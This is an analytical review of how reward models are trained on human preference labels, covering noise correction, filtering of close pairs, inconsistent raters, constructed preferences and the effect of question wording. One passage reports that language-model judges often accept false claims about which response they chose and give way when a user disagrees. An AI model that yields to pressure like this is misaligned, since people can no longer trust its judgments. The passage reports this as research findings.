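Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, use this idea to train two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those pairs. This is meant to stop a model from repeatedly discarding the labels that would correct its mistakes. The models also train on the pairs in order, from the widest reward gap to the narrowest.

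Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, checked labels on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and first built a reward model from about a million of them. People verified some of these labels, and language models judged others. If this model gave the recorded winner of a new pair a probability above 50%, they kept the label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again after seeing similar examples labelled by people. A second check used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, and kept a pair if this model and at least one other automatic judge agreed with its label. The checks kept 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the researchers also swapped the winner and loser in pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, and added these to the training set.

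Another option is to keep pairs with close ratings but train only on the chosen response. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO on UltraFeedback pairs whose AI-generated ratings differed clearly. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model to write the chosen response.

The next table gives the main results. The rows use different models and tests, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

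| Work and treatment of doubtful pairs | Test | Comparison | With treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: drop them | RewardBench, 40% of training labels flipped | 64.4% (ordinary training) | 74.4% |
| Liu and colleagues: reverse their labels | Average of seven benchmarks | 85.8% (discarded pairs left out) | 88.6% |
| Pang and colleagues: fine-tune on the chosen response | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 9.4% (ordinary DPO) | 14.4% |
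| Pang and colleagues: same treatment | Arena-Hard, win rate | 20.4% (ordinary DPO) | 16.6% |

Filtering accounts for only part of the ten-point gain in the first row. A single model that sorted the pairs but dropped none scored 71.5%. One that dropped pairs according to its own losses scored 67.6%, which supports the use of a second model. The full method also did better with the original, unflipped labels (77.6% against 66.5%), either because many of those labels were already bad or because the method helps for other reasons.

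High losses were nevertheless a good guide to artificial flips. When 40% of labels were flipped, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels. Dropping that highest-loss 40% would leave about 11% of the remaining labels wrong. For human contradictions, that 83% share could be much lower, because people contradict themselves more often on close pairs, where the model's prediction is weak and neither label produces a high loss.

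Zhang and colleagues also looked for naturally unreliable pairs in the HH dataset by tracking each pair's loss during training. They trained reward models on subsets half the size of the dataset, used these reward models to train language models, and had GPT-4 compare the responses. On helpfulness, the subset with low, steady losses led to 40.7% wins and 21.6% defeats, compared with 32.0% and 25.0% for the full dataset. A subset of "ambiguous" pairs, whose losses fluctuated and whose labels the model predicted at close to chance, led to 25.3% wins and 47.4% defeats. But on harmlessness, the ambiguous subset won slightly more often than it lost (23.3% against 18.0%). The experiment also tested ambiguous pairs only on their own, and they might still be useful alongside clear ones.

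### Why did reversing labels help?

Reversing the discarded labels improved the reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. If they had all been random, reversing them would only have added more random labels. The reversed labels may instead have taught the new reward model to imitate the models that had checked them, and so raised its benchmark scores. In either case, we learn little about people who change their minds, because Liu and colleagues had put all the human-labelled pairs in the first stage, and the large automatic stage mostly corrected labels that other models had produced.

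Their smaller experiments with human annotators are more informative about what to do with a doubtful pair. A reward model trained on the starting data scored 71.0%. Adding pairs that annotators had checked using only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4%. The score rose to 72.1% when annotators also had written guidance on what to look for in each pair, and to 74.2% when they had search engines, code execution and other tools as well. The first increase could easily be chance, because the sets of pairs used for the different conditions differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, but the last increase is much larger, at 2.1 points.

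When a rater can't tell which of two medical answers is correct, giving her a way to look it up may be better than removing the pair. This would help less when raters disagree about tone. Filtering with language models alone, without human examples, was a poor substitute because it raised the benchmark score by only 0.1 points.

### Can close pairs help without a winner?

Pang and colleagues switch to supervised fine-tuning because DPO can make both responses in a close pair less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so training can widen the gap even as both fall. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this by directly raising the probability of the chosen response. It also assumes less about the label, because the chosen response has to be good but doesn't have to be better than the other one. Learning to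 write one of two recipes does no harm if a rater would be happy with either, but if both are bad, fine-tuning teaches the model to write a bad one.

The experiments support keeping some close pairs, but the benefit seems sensitive to how many are used and which ones. Removing the final fine-tuning stage lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so the close pairs did help. However, fine-tuning on 18,653 pairs instead of 7,387 reduced that win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and fine-tuning on 30,653 reduced it to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. Swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth reduced it from 14.4% to 8.7%. The decline on Arena-Hard is another reason for caution, although a second base model, Mistral-7B, improved on AlpacaEval 2 without getting worse on Arena-Hard.

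A "close" pair here is also not necessarily one with low human agreement. Two responses may have similar AI ratings because the rating model missed an obvious mistake, while people might agree perfectly about which one is better. The remedy also can't be applied directly to a separate reward model, which scores responses but doesn't write them. The closest equivalent for a reward model is a target near 0.5.

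### Removing close pairs makes the test easier

Developers sometimes also remove close pairs from the test data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model on only 291 "much better" judgments, because raters had repeated their "slightly better" choices less often in the three-day retest. This left out 382 judgments with a winner and all 148 ties. If the model had predicted the "slightly better" choices only as well as the raters repeated them, its accuracy on all judgments with a winner would have been about 65%, compared with 72.8% on the "much better" judgments alone.

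Accuracy rises on an easier test even if the model stays the same. Suppose that half of the pairs in a test set have a choice probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.6. A model that always identifies the more popular response will match 77.5% of the labels. Without the close pairs, it will match 95%. Selecting cases by the model's own confidence can have a similar effect. In the same paper, accuracy rose from 72.8% on all 291 judgments to 88.8% on the quarter about which the model was most confident.

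A filtered test set can also make filtered training look better than it is. Suppose a model trained only on clear pairs matches 95% of the labels on clear pairs and 50% on close pairs, no better than guessing, while a model trained on all pairs matches 93% and 60%. On a test set with equal numbers of clear and close pairs, the model trained on all pairs scores higher, 76.5% to 72.5%, but it scores lower, 93% to 95%, if the close pairs are removed.

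The simplest remedy is to leave the test set unfiltered and report accuracy separately for each level of preference strength, as Meta did for Llama 2. Log loss is also useful on close pairs, where even a perfect model can't predict individual choices much better than chance but can still predict how evenly people split.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Removing a rater makes most sense if the inconsistency comes from carelessness that affects all of her answers. It is more drastic than removing a pair, because it also discards her clear judgments, and the remaining raters' opinions may differ on average from those of the original group.

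Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a difference in PluriHarms, where annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how many verdicts would change if the same number of annotators were removed at random. If nine people split five to four, removing four of them at random reverses the majority 36% of the time.

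The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the analysis in the body compares the two halves. If both halves contributed equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

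The scale could produce part of this link. Suppose that two annotators' ratings each vary around their usual opinion with a standard deviation of 20 points, but nobody can enter more than 100. The stricter annotator's usual opinion of a set of prompts is 90, and the more lenient one's is 75. Their recorded averages will be about 86 and 74. Two ratings by the stricter annotator will differ by at least 15 points about 45% of the time, compared with 57% for the more lenient one. The stricter annotator looks more consistent only because the limit of 100 removes some of her variation. Removing the more lenient annotator would then make the data stricter but no more reliable.

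Careless answers could also produce the link. If an annotator would normally rate a prompt 90 for harmfulness but enters a random number a third of the time, her average falls to about 77. She would look both inconsistent and lenient, and removing her would be reasonable. Random answers on a bounded scale lean towards leniency whenever the true rating is near the top, although Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary noise models are poorly equipped to handle errors that all lean this way.

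A developer could check for a ceiling effect by asking the same annotators which of two prompts is more harmful, since a comparison has no upper limit. Adding prompts with undisputed ratings would help identify random answers.

A simple cut-off will also misclassify many raters. Suppose a developer gives each rater 20 repeated pairs and removes anyone who repeats fewer than 12 choices. A rater who repeats 68% of her choices in the long run has a 16% chance of removal, while one who clicks at random has a 25% chance of staying. More repeats would reduce both errors, but they would not catch a rater who always chooses the longer answer, because she contradicts herself only when the lengths are nearly equal.

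Screening people by background instead would probably do little to reduce inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures explained little or none of its variation. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model. A developer could test removal by training one model with these raters, one without them and one without an equal number of randomly chosen raters, then comparing the models on new judgments from people who had not gone through the filter.

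## What goes wrong when constructed preferences are treated as noise?

Correcting for flips and removing inconsistent raters both assume that a contradiction is a failed report of a preference the rater already had. Psychologists have known for more than fifty years about contradictions that don't fit this description. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two example bets pay almost the same on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

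The 173 students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but put a higher price on the riskier bet in 88% of pairs. Of these students, 127 asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips could explain this. Their "null model" is the random-flip model with two flip rates, one for choices and one for prices. The model lets us calculate p(1 − p) from the answers, where p is the chance that someone really prefers the safer bet. This number can't exceed 0.25, but it came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in three experiments. Sampling error could push it slightly over the limit, but then p would have to be about one half, and the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of answers, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

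Indifference doesn't explain the reversals well either. Students who chose the safer bet rated the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their ratings averaged 3.10 when they later reversed that preference and 3.06 when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the explanation that people judge the bets differently in the two tasks. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the risk. A choice has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. One participant said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the payoffs when pricing.

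In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concludes from this and later research that people often construct their preferences while answering when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar. He uses Payne, Bettman and Johnson's term "adaptive decision maker" for someone who suits the method to the task, for example by relying on the most important attribute or ignoring small differences. Different frames bring different reasons to mind, which can change the choice.

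Slovic also describes an experiment in which participants adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they were equally good. When participants later had to choose between them, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than picking at random as indifference would suggest. A rater might similarly give two responses the same score and still consistently choose one of them. Converting ratings into preference pairs could therefore produce different labels from asking raters to choose directly.

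### Do people discover stable preferences instead?

The main rival account is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have coherent preferences but need practice and incentives to act on them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar task may be biased, but their later, considered choices reflect what they wanted all along.

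Slovic reviews mixed evidence. Grether and Plott tried to discredit the reversals in 1979 by paying participants more carefully and letting them express indifference, among other precautions, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That fits Plott's hypothesis, although penalties might also teach people to be consistent without revealing what they already wanted. Even in the 1971 study, nine of the eleven participants the experimenters interviewed about their reversals eventually changed an answer. Three of the nine did so only after seeing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their points. The other two participants refused.

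Simon (2008) found that preference changes faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon takes this as evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later ones. But the return to a baseline also suggests that something stable persists between decisions, which supports Plott's view.

Preference raters work under conditions in which even Plott would expect bias. They usually judge each pair once, and nobody can tell them afterwards whether they chose correctly between a kind reply and a candid one. The biases he describes also need not be random, since a rater who hasn't yet discovered her preference may lean the same way every time. Noise correction doesn't remove such errors, so a developer can object to a uniform flip rate without settling the psychological debate. The debate matters more for deciding what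 the developer should aim at, because on Plott's view there is a right answer to find.

### The questionnaire's mix of wordings sets the reward

Suppose a rater compares two replies to a grieving user, where reply A is candid and reply B is kinder. When asked which reply is more useful (wording 1), she always picks A. When asked which is better for this person (wording 2), she picks A 40% of the time. The developer intended the two questions to mean the same thing. She never mislabels by accident, but the developer assumes that she reverses 20% of her labels by mistake and trains the reward model on that assumption. The table shows the reward gap in A's favour under label smoothing, ordinary training and noise correction.

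| Judgments using wording 2 | Labels for A | Smoothed gap | Ordinary gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.39 | infinite | infinite |
| Half | 70% | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All | 40% | −0.24 | −0.41 | −0.69 |

The rater and the replies are the same in every row, so the questionnaire alone determines the size and direction of the gap. The reward model favours B when more than five sixths of the judgments come from wording 2.

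Collecting more labels doesn't solve this problem. With 10,000 labels split equally between the wordings, a 95% confidence interval for the corrected gap would run from about 1.5 to 1.7. That is a precise estimate of what this questionnaire produces, but it doesn't show whether half is the right share for each wording. A developer who used only wording 2 could get an equally precise estimate of −0.69.

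A retest wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the developer deliberately varied the wording. Suppose the original judgments used each wording equally often, and the developer attributes all disagreement to slips.

| How the developer repeats the question | Agreement | Inferred flip rate | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same wording | 76% | 14% | 1.25 |
| In a wording chosen at random each time | 58% | 30% | infinite |
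| Once in each wording | 40% | none fits | none |

From the second design, the developer would conclude that the rater firmly prefers A but reports that preference unreliably. Only the third design reveals the mistake, because it produces agreement below 50%, which independent slips can't do. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected their null model because they got the same kind of result, one that was impossible under the model.

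### False confidence and a hidden frame

With a corrected gap of 1.61, the model predicts that the rater will choose A 83% of the time. Under wording 2, she chooses it 40% of the time, so the model's average log loss there is 1.15, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% on every pair. Averaged over both wordings, the corrected model has a loss of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. The correction has only made the model more confident about an average across the two wordings, when it was supposed to recover a preference that slips had obscured.

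The correction also magnifies the questionnaire's influence. Using only wording 2, instead of equal shares of the wordings, changes the ordinary gap by 1.25 and the corrected gap by 2.30.

The reward model's input doesn't include the question raters were asked, so nobody can see from the finished model how that question influenced their judgments. Two companies could hire the same people to judge the same replies, ask slightly different questions, and train assistants with opposite manners, yet both would describe their assistants as trained on human preferences.

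The influence of the question's wording is even harder to notice if the wording varies with the topic. Suppose a developer asks raters "Which reply is more useful?" for medical prompts and "Which reply is better for this person?" for personal ones. The reward model can detect the topic, so it may learn to favour candour in medicine and kindness elsewhere. That could look like the raters' considered judgment about medicine, even though it came from the wording of the question.

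### Contested prompts disappear

Filtering avoids the exaggerated gap, but the removed pairs tend to be the ones where two good considerations conflict. If a fifth of prompts are contested in this way, and a filter keeps 40% of those pairs and 90% of the others, contested prompts fall to a tenth of the training set.

After filtering, the reward model has to score replies to grieving users using what it learned from easier comparisons, such as between a tidy answer and a messy one. The remaining labels may also be one-sided, as when raters answer once under each wording and only choices of A survive the filter.

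Losses that give less weight to surprising labels can have a similar effect. If most judgments use wording 1, each choice of B under wording 2 will look like a probable labeling error, even though only those labels record the other consideration.

### How far do harm ratings depend on wording?

The two-wordings example is hypothetical, and there is fairly little direct evidence from AI training data. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts in PluriHarms that asked for the same thing in different words, then compared the harm ratings each annotator gave them. Across three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels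 while suppressing automatic shutdown.

| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators | Average rating, first prompt | Average rating, second prompt | Differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding reactor controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

The averages are more informative than the headline figure. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators gave the two wordings very different ratings, but the average barely moved. Random variation would produce this pattern, and so would wordings that affect different people in opposite ways. Only the reactor prompts show a clear shift in one direction, so the evidence that wording systematically changes harm ratings comes largely from that pair.

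Whether the prompts are equivalent is also debatable. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks about senior executives' degrees and the other about the chief executive's college and major, but they count as equivalent because both are harmless. (Without them, the share of large differences rises to 23%.) The first app prompt specifies "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere, the same analysis treats a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason to expect a lower rating. One researcher made all these judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that independent validation would help.

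Since no annotator rated an identical prompt twice, there is no baseline for ordinary variation. In PRISM, 20% of near-identical items received scores at least 15 points apart, compared with 29% for the three PluriHarms pairs. The datasets differ too much for a careful comparison, but much of the 29% could be ordinary variation.

The rewording was also in the prompts, which a reward model reads, so the model could learn that people find one phrasing more alarming than another, and perhaps it should. The hidden influence in the two-wordings example comes instead from the question on the rater's form. Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own small survey, but it had 15 participants and found a significant effect for only one of two prompt pairs, so it doesn't settle much.

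### Fifty raters and 200 swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response with a question about why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the other response, labeled as the one the participant had selected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed or ignored 91%. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate of 87%.

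In one case, a participant had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. That answer mentioned the devil's association with Venus. The page then displayed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

However, only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on details of the swapped response. Another 69 (34.5%) gave reasons that fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. So in about a third of cases, participants seem to have remembered their original reasons, though they didn't mention the swap. Some may have suspected a technical fault and carried on.

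Missing a swap also doesn't show that a participant's preference changed. The participants never chose again, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have repeated their choices. Someone with a stable preference could overlook a swap because the page displayed only one response and the two were similar. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses, and the dataset records the original choice. Wu leaves retests to future work. The next step would be to show participants the same pairs a few days later and check whether those who had defended a swapped response were more likely to choose it than those whose choices hadn't been swapped. Wu cites an experiment with faces in which swaps did carry over into later choices.

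Participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, which suggests that many of the choices were close. Close choices would make swaps easier to miss, and they are at least as consistent with indifference as with constructed preferences.

Using language models as judges may not avoid these problems. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, and nine of them almost always objected. But some were relying on the reasons they had written earlier. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only its choice, it accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Models gave in more often when the user openly disagreed, with the typical model doing so 91% of the time. Judging each pair in a fresh conversation would avoid this kind of pressure, but the wording of the instructions would still influence the judge.

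### What happened when Wu flipped labels

Wu also trained reward models on HH after randomly reversing some labels. For the smaller model, DeBERTa, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average reward gap shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B.

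Wu sees the shrinkage in reward gaps as damage that standard evaluation fails to detect. This is a good argument against monitoring accuracy alone, but Bradley-Terry training should produce smaller gaps when labels are flipped. If people actually choose response A over B 90% of the time, flipping 16% of the labels lowers the best-fitting reward gap from 2.2 to 1.2. Accuracy doesn't change because A still ranks first.

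Flipping labels did make the rankings of responses somewhat worse. With 30% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the version trained on unaltered labels. It also relied more on length, with the correlation between length and reward rising from 0.16 to 0.29. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit disappeared at 50% flips, because labels flipped half the time carry no information. The flawed models still gave higher scores to the responses they picked from larger sets, but any scoring rule would do this, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight.

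Most surprisingly, when Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of training pairs with the widest reward gaps, the reward model stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed its ability to tell good responses from bad. After the narrow-gap reversals, DeBERTa disagreed with its unaltered version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the wide-gap reversals. If this holds up, it seriously undermines the view that errors on close pairs are relatively harmless.

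Wu suggests that the model learns more from close pairs. That is true when labels are correct, but a reversed label causes the largest update when the pair is clear, so one would expect reversals on clear pairs to do more harm. The result needs replication before anyone designs a training method around it.

Wu's experiment also provides little evidence about people who waver. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which trains the model to consistently prefer the wrong response in those pairs. A rater who finds a choice close would favour each response some of the time, and her labels would pull the gap between the two responses' rewards towards zero. Wu also didn't train any reward model with a noise-corrected loss, so the claim that such losses fail on constructed preferences is supported by argument, not by this experiment.

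### Is a choice made in 75% of contexts good enough?

One defence of current practice is that a 75% share reflects a weak preference that a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly accept this defence for constructed preferences. A language model often can't know what a user has in mind, so an average over plausible situations may be the best guide available.

But this argument supports ordinary training or soft labels. If an annotator prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, they give a reward gap of 1.10. Correcting for a flip rate of 20% would raise the gap to 2.40, which treats most of the contexts in which she preferred B as mistakes.

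The defence also depends on which contexts the developer sampled. Few questionnaires use more than one or two wordings. Suppose choice probabilities vary across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3, as they do across the two in the example. An average over two randomly chosen wordings then has a standard error of 0.21, however many people answer each one. With ten wordings, it falls to 0.09. A developer who wants to estimate how often people prefer A across contexts therefore needs to sample more contexts, because collecting more labels in the same ones doesn't reduce this error.

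### Can a richer noise model absorb the effect?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider a different objection the strongest version of the standard view. Researchers already have models with separate parameters for each annotator or item, and they could add parameters for each frame. Each of the two wordings would then have its own choice probability, leaving nothing for a flip rate to explain.

This adequately describes the data if the developer has recorded the frame and used more than one frame for the same or similar pairs. If every pair of medical answers came with wording 1, no model could separate raters' liking for candour in medical answers from the effect of a question that encouraged it.

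Even a perfect description of the rater's choices leaves open which reward to use. Suppose the rater picks A 80% of the time under wording 1 and 40% under wording 2, which correspond to gaps of 1.39 and −0.41 in log-odds. A natural model would split these into a reward gap of 0.49 and wording effects of +0.90 and −0.90. But the predictions stay the same if we add 0.90 to the reward gap and subtract it from both wording effects, or do the reverse. Reward gaps of 1.39, 0.49 and −0.41 therefore fit the data equally well. Choosing 0.49 means judging the two wordings to be equally good ways to ask the question.

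Ghafouri and colleagues reply that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, and that inconsistency tends towards permissive harm ratings. The first point is more persuasive, because a statistical model can estimate how much an answer depends on the frame, but someone still has to decide whether the reward should depend on the frame too. The second is weaker, since a richer model could account for that tendency.

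### Which influences count as reasons?

Some frame effects should clearly be averaged away. Suppose a rater clicks the left-hand response 40% of the time without considering either response, and otherwise picks A with probability 0.83. If the software shuffles the order, A wins 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of her labels. Clicking left 40% of the time then has the same effect as a flip rate of 20%, so noise correction correctly gives a gap of 1.61.

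The rater who saw two wordings equally often also chose A 70% of the time, and noise correction gave her the same gap of 1.61. The correction is right for the rater influenced by position, because being on the left doesn't make a reply better, but wrong for her, because being kind to a grieving person might. Noise correction is appropriate for influences that give no reason to prefer a response. Calling an influence noise is therefore partly a judgment about what should matter, and we can't make that judgment by measuring a flip rate.

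Asking raters for their reasons is an unreliable way to make that judgment. Wu describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. It may be better to tell raters what influenced them and let them reconsider, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did in their interviews. Most people would probably withdraw a choice if they learned that it depended on screen position, but fewer would if they learned that the question had made them think about the user's feelings. The conversation also frames the choice, though, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer put increasing pressure on people who wouldn't change their answers.

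Many influences fall in between. A rater who has just read ten long replies may prefer a short one because she is tired of reading. That is a good reason for her, but it doesn't apply to a user who asked one question and wants a full answer. For that user, the developer should vary the order of the tasks to average out the effect. If the user is reading on a phone between meetings, though, the tired rater's preference may be a better guide than a rested rater's.

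## What can replace noise correction for constructed preferences?

If a frame gives raters real reasons to choose differently, it is wrong to treat some of their choices as mistakes. The developer still needs something to train on, and the question raters are asked is the easiest thing to change.

### Changing what raters see and are asked

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short paths that a delivery van took across a grid. Everyone first learned that the van loses a point or two with each move, earns one point for a coin, and earns 50 for reaching the destination. Two sensible ways to compare such paths are by the score so far and by the best final score the van could still reach. A path that collects a coin while leading away from the destination does well by the first measure and badly by the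 second.

The researchers tried three ways to move raters towards one rule or the other: displaying the relevant figure next to each path, training raters to calculate it, and changing only the question. In the last experiment, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of choices that fitted each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

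| Change | Raters per group | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures displayed | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing raters the figures had a large effect, even without instructions to use them. But developers can do this only if they already know the correct reward. Training raters also worked, except when they learned the harder rule in one game and then had to apply it in another. Those raters reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

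Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but it has the weakest evidence. It had a significant effect for only one of the two rules. The significance tests also treat hundreds of choices as independent, although they came from only nine people per group. If two of the nine had followed the new question exactly, that alone would explain the ten-point rise. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people recruited for this experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In a follow-up where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted choices towards another. A developer should therefore test a new wording before relying on it.

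Labels that fit a rule better don't always produce a better reward model. In most of the experiments, the reward learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the one learned from the control group. But training raters to use the score accumulated so far had the opposite result, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from choices that follow that rule.

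### Does this manufacture the preference it measures?

One could object that the raters' choices became more consistent only because the researchers told them what to prefer. This is nearly what happened in the training experiment. Raters practised with feedback on which answers were correct, and the researchers then asked them which path had the highest score so far. Their answers show that they could estimate a score but give little evidence of which path they would want the van to take.

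Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave a person's underlying reward alone and change only how the person turns it into a choice. This is a fair defence for the game, because the raters had all learned the same scoring and both rules are legitimate ways of applying it. It is less convincing when a rater compares two responses to a grieving user, because nobody has taught the rater how much weight to give candour.

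The researchers also asked the trained raters how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the best final score but only 4.2 for the score so far. People evidently applied a rule they only partly accepted, and the researchers could not have learned this from the labels alone.

A developer can get the same false reassurance with text. Asking "Which reply contains fewer errors?" instead of "Which reply is better?" would probably raise retest agreement, because the new question leaves kindness out. That is fine if the developer wants to measure accuracy and describes the labels that way. A narrower question also helps when raters have been interpreting a vague word differently. But if the rater wavered because two considerations conflict, it only hides the conflict. Asking raters afterwards whether they endorse the criterion,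 as in the van experiment, is an easy check.

### Recording the frame and choosing its weight

A developer can use several questions rather than one and record which question produced each label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for different rules, because each dataset contains information the other lacks. In their example, labels made under one rule show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels made under the other show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

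The overall choice probability is then a weighted average over contexts:

P(A over B) = Σ π(c) · σ(gap in c),

where the sum runs over every context c, the gap in c is the reward gap in that context, and π(c) is the context's weight. Ordinary training uses the same average, but the weights come from whatever mix of contexts the dataset happens to contain. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". They prove that, with plentiful data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses across all the hidden contexts.

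In the HH dataset, some raters judged which response was more helpful and honest, while others judged which was less harmful. A reward model trained on the combined data receives only the conversations as input, not the criterion behind each label, so the relative size of the two parts affects how it trades helpfulness against harmlessness.

A developer who has recorded the frame for each label can choose how much weight each frame gets. Suppose raters pick the candid reply 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, and four fifths of the labels use the second wording. Ordinary training gives the candid reply a choice probability of 48%. If the developer thinks the two wordings deserve equal weight, the probability should be 60%. Giving each label from the first wording a weight of 2.5 and each label from the second a weight of 0.625 achieves this. Unequal weights reduce precision,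 so 10,000 labels weighted this way are about as informative as 6,400 equally weighted ones.

This works only if the software assigns the wordings at random. As the example of medical and personal prompts showed, a developer who gives each topic its own wording can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the topic. A similar problem would arise if raters chose the wording, or if the developer switched to a new one halfway through the project.

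Frames also differ in whether they occur when people use the finished model. A user may be at work or at home, a beginner or an expert, and the language model can sometimes infer which. It can then use the reward for that context without averaging across contexts. The wording of a rater's questionnaire occurs only during rating, so the developer has to decide in advance how much weight to give each wording.

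### Averaging choices or averaging rewards

The formula above averages choice probabilities, which ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while the students who need the grant lose a great deal if the chatbot omits it.

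For example, suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and prefer the answer without the grant 70% of the time, while the other 20% prefer it only 1% of the time. On average, users choose the answer without the grant 56% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.25 higher than the answer with the grant. The reward gaps in the two groups are 0.85 and −4.60, and their weighted average is −0.24, which puts the answer with the grant ahead.

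In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) average the rewards. This seems better for the chatbot, but it assumes that a lopsided choice reflects a strong preference. People can be nearly unanimous about something trivial, as in the spelling-mistake example. A developer who averages rewards should therefore have some other evidence of what is at stake, such as whether a student misses out on funding.

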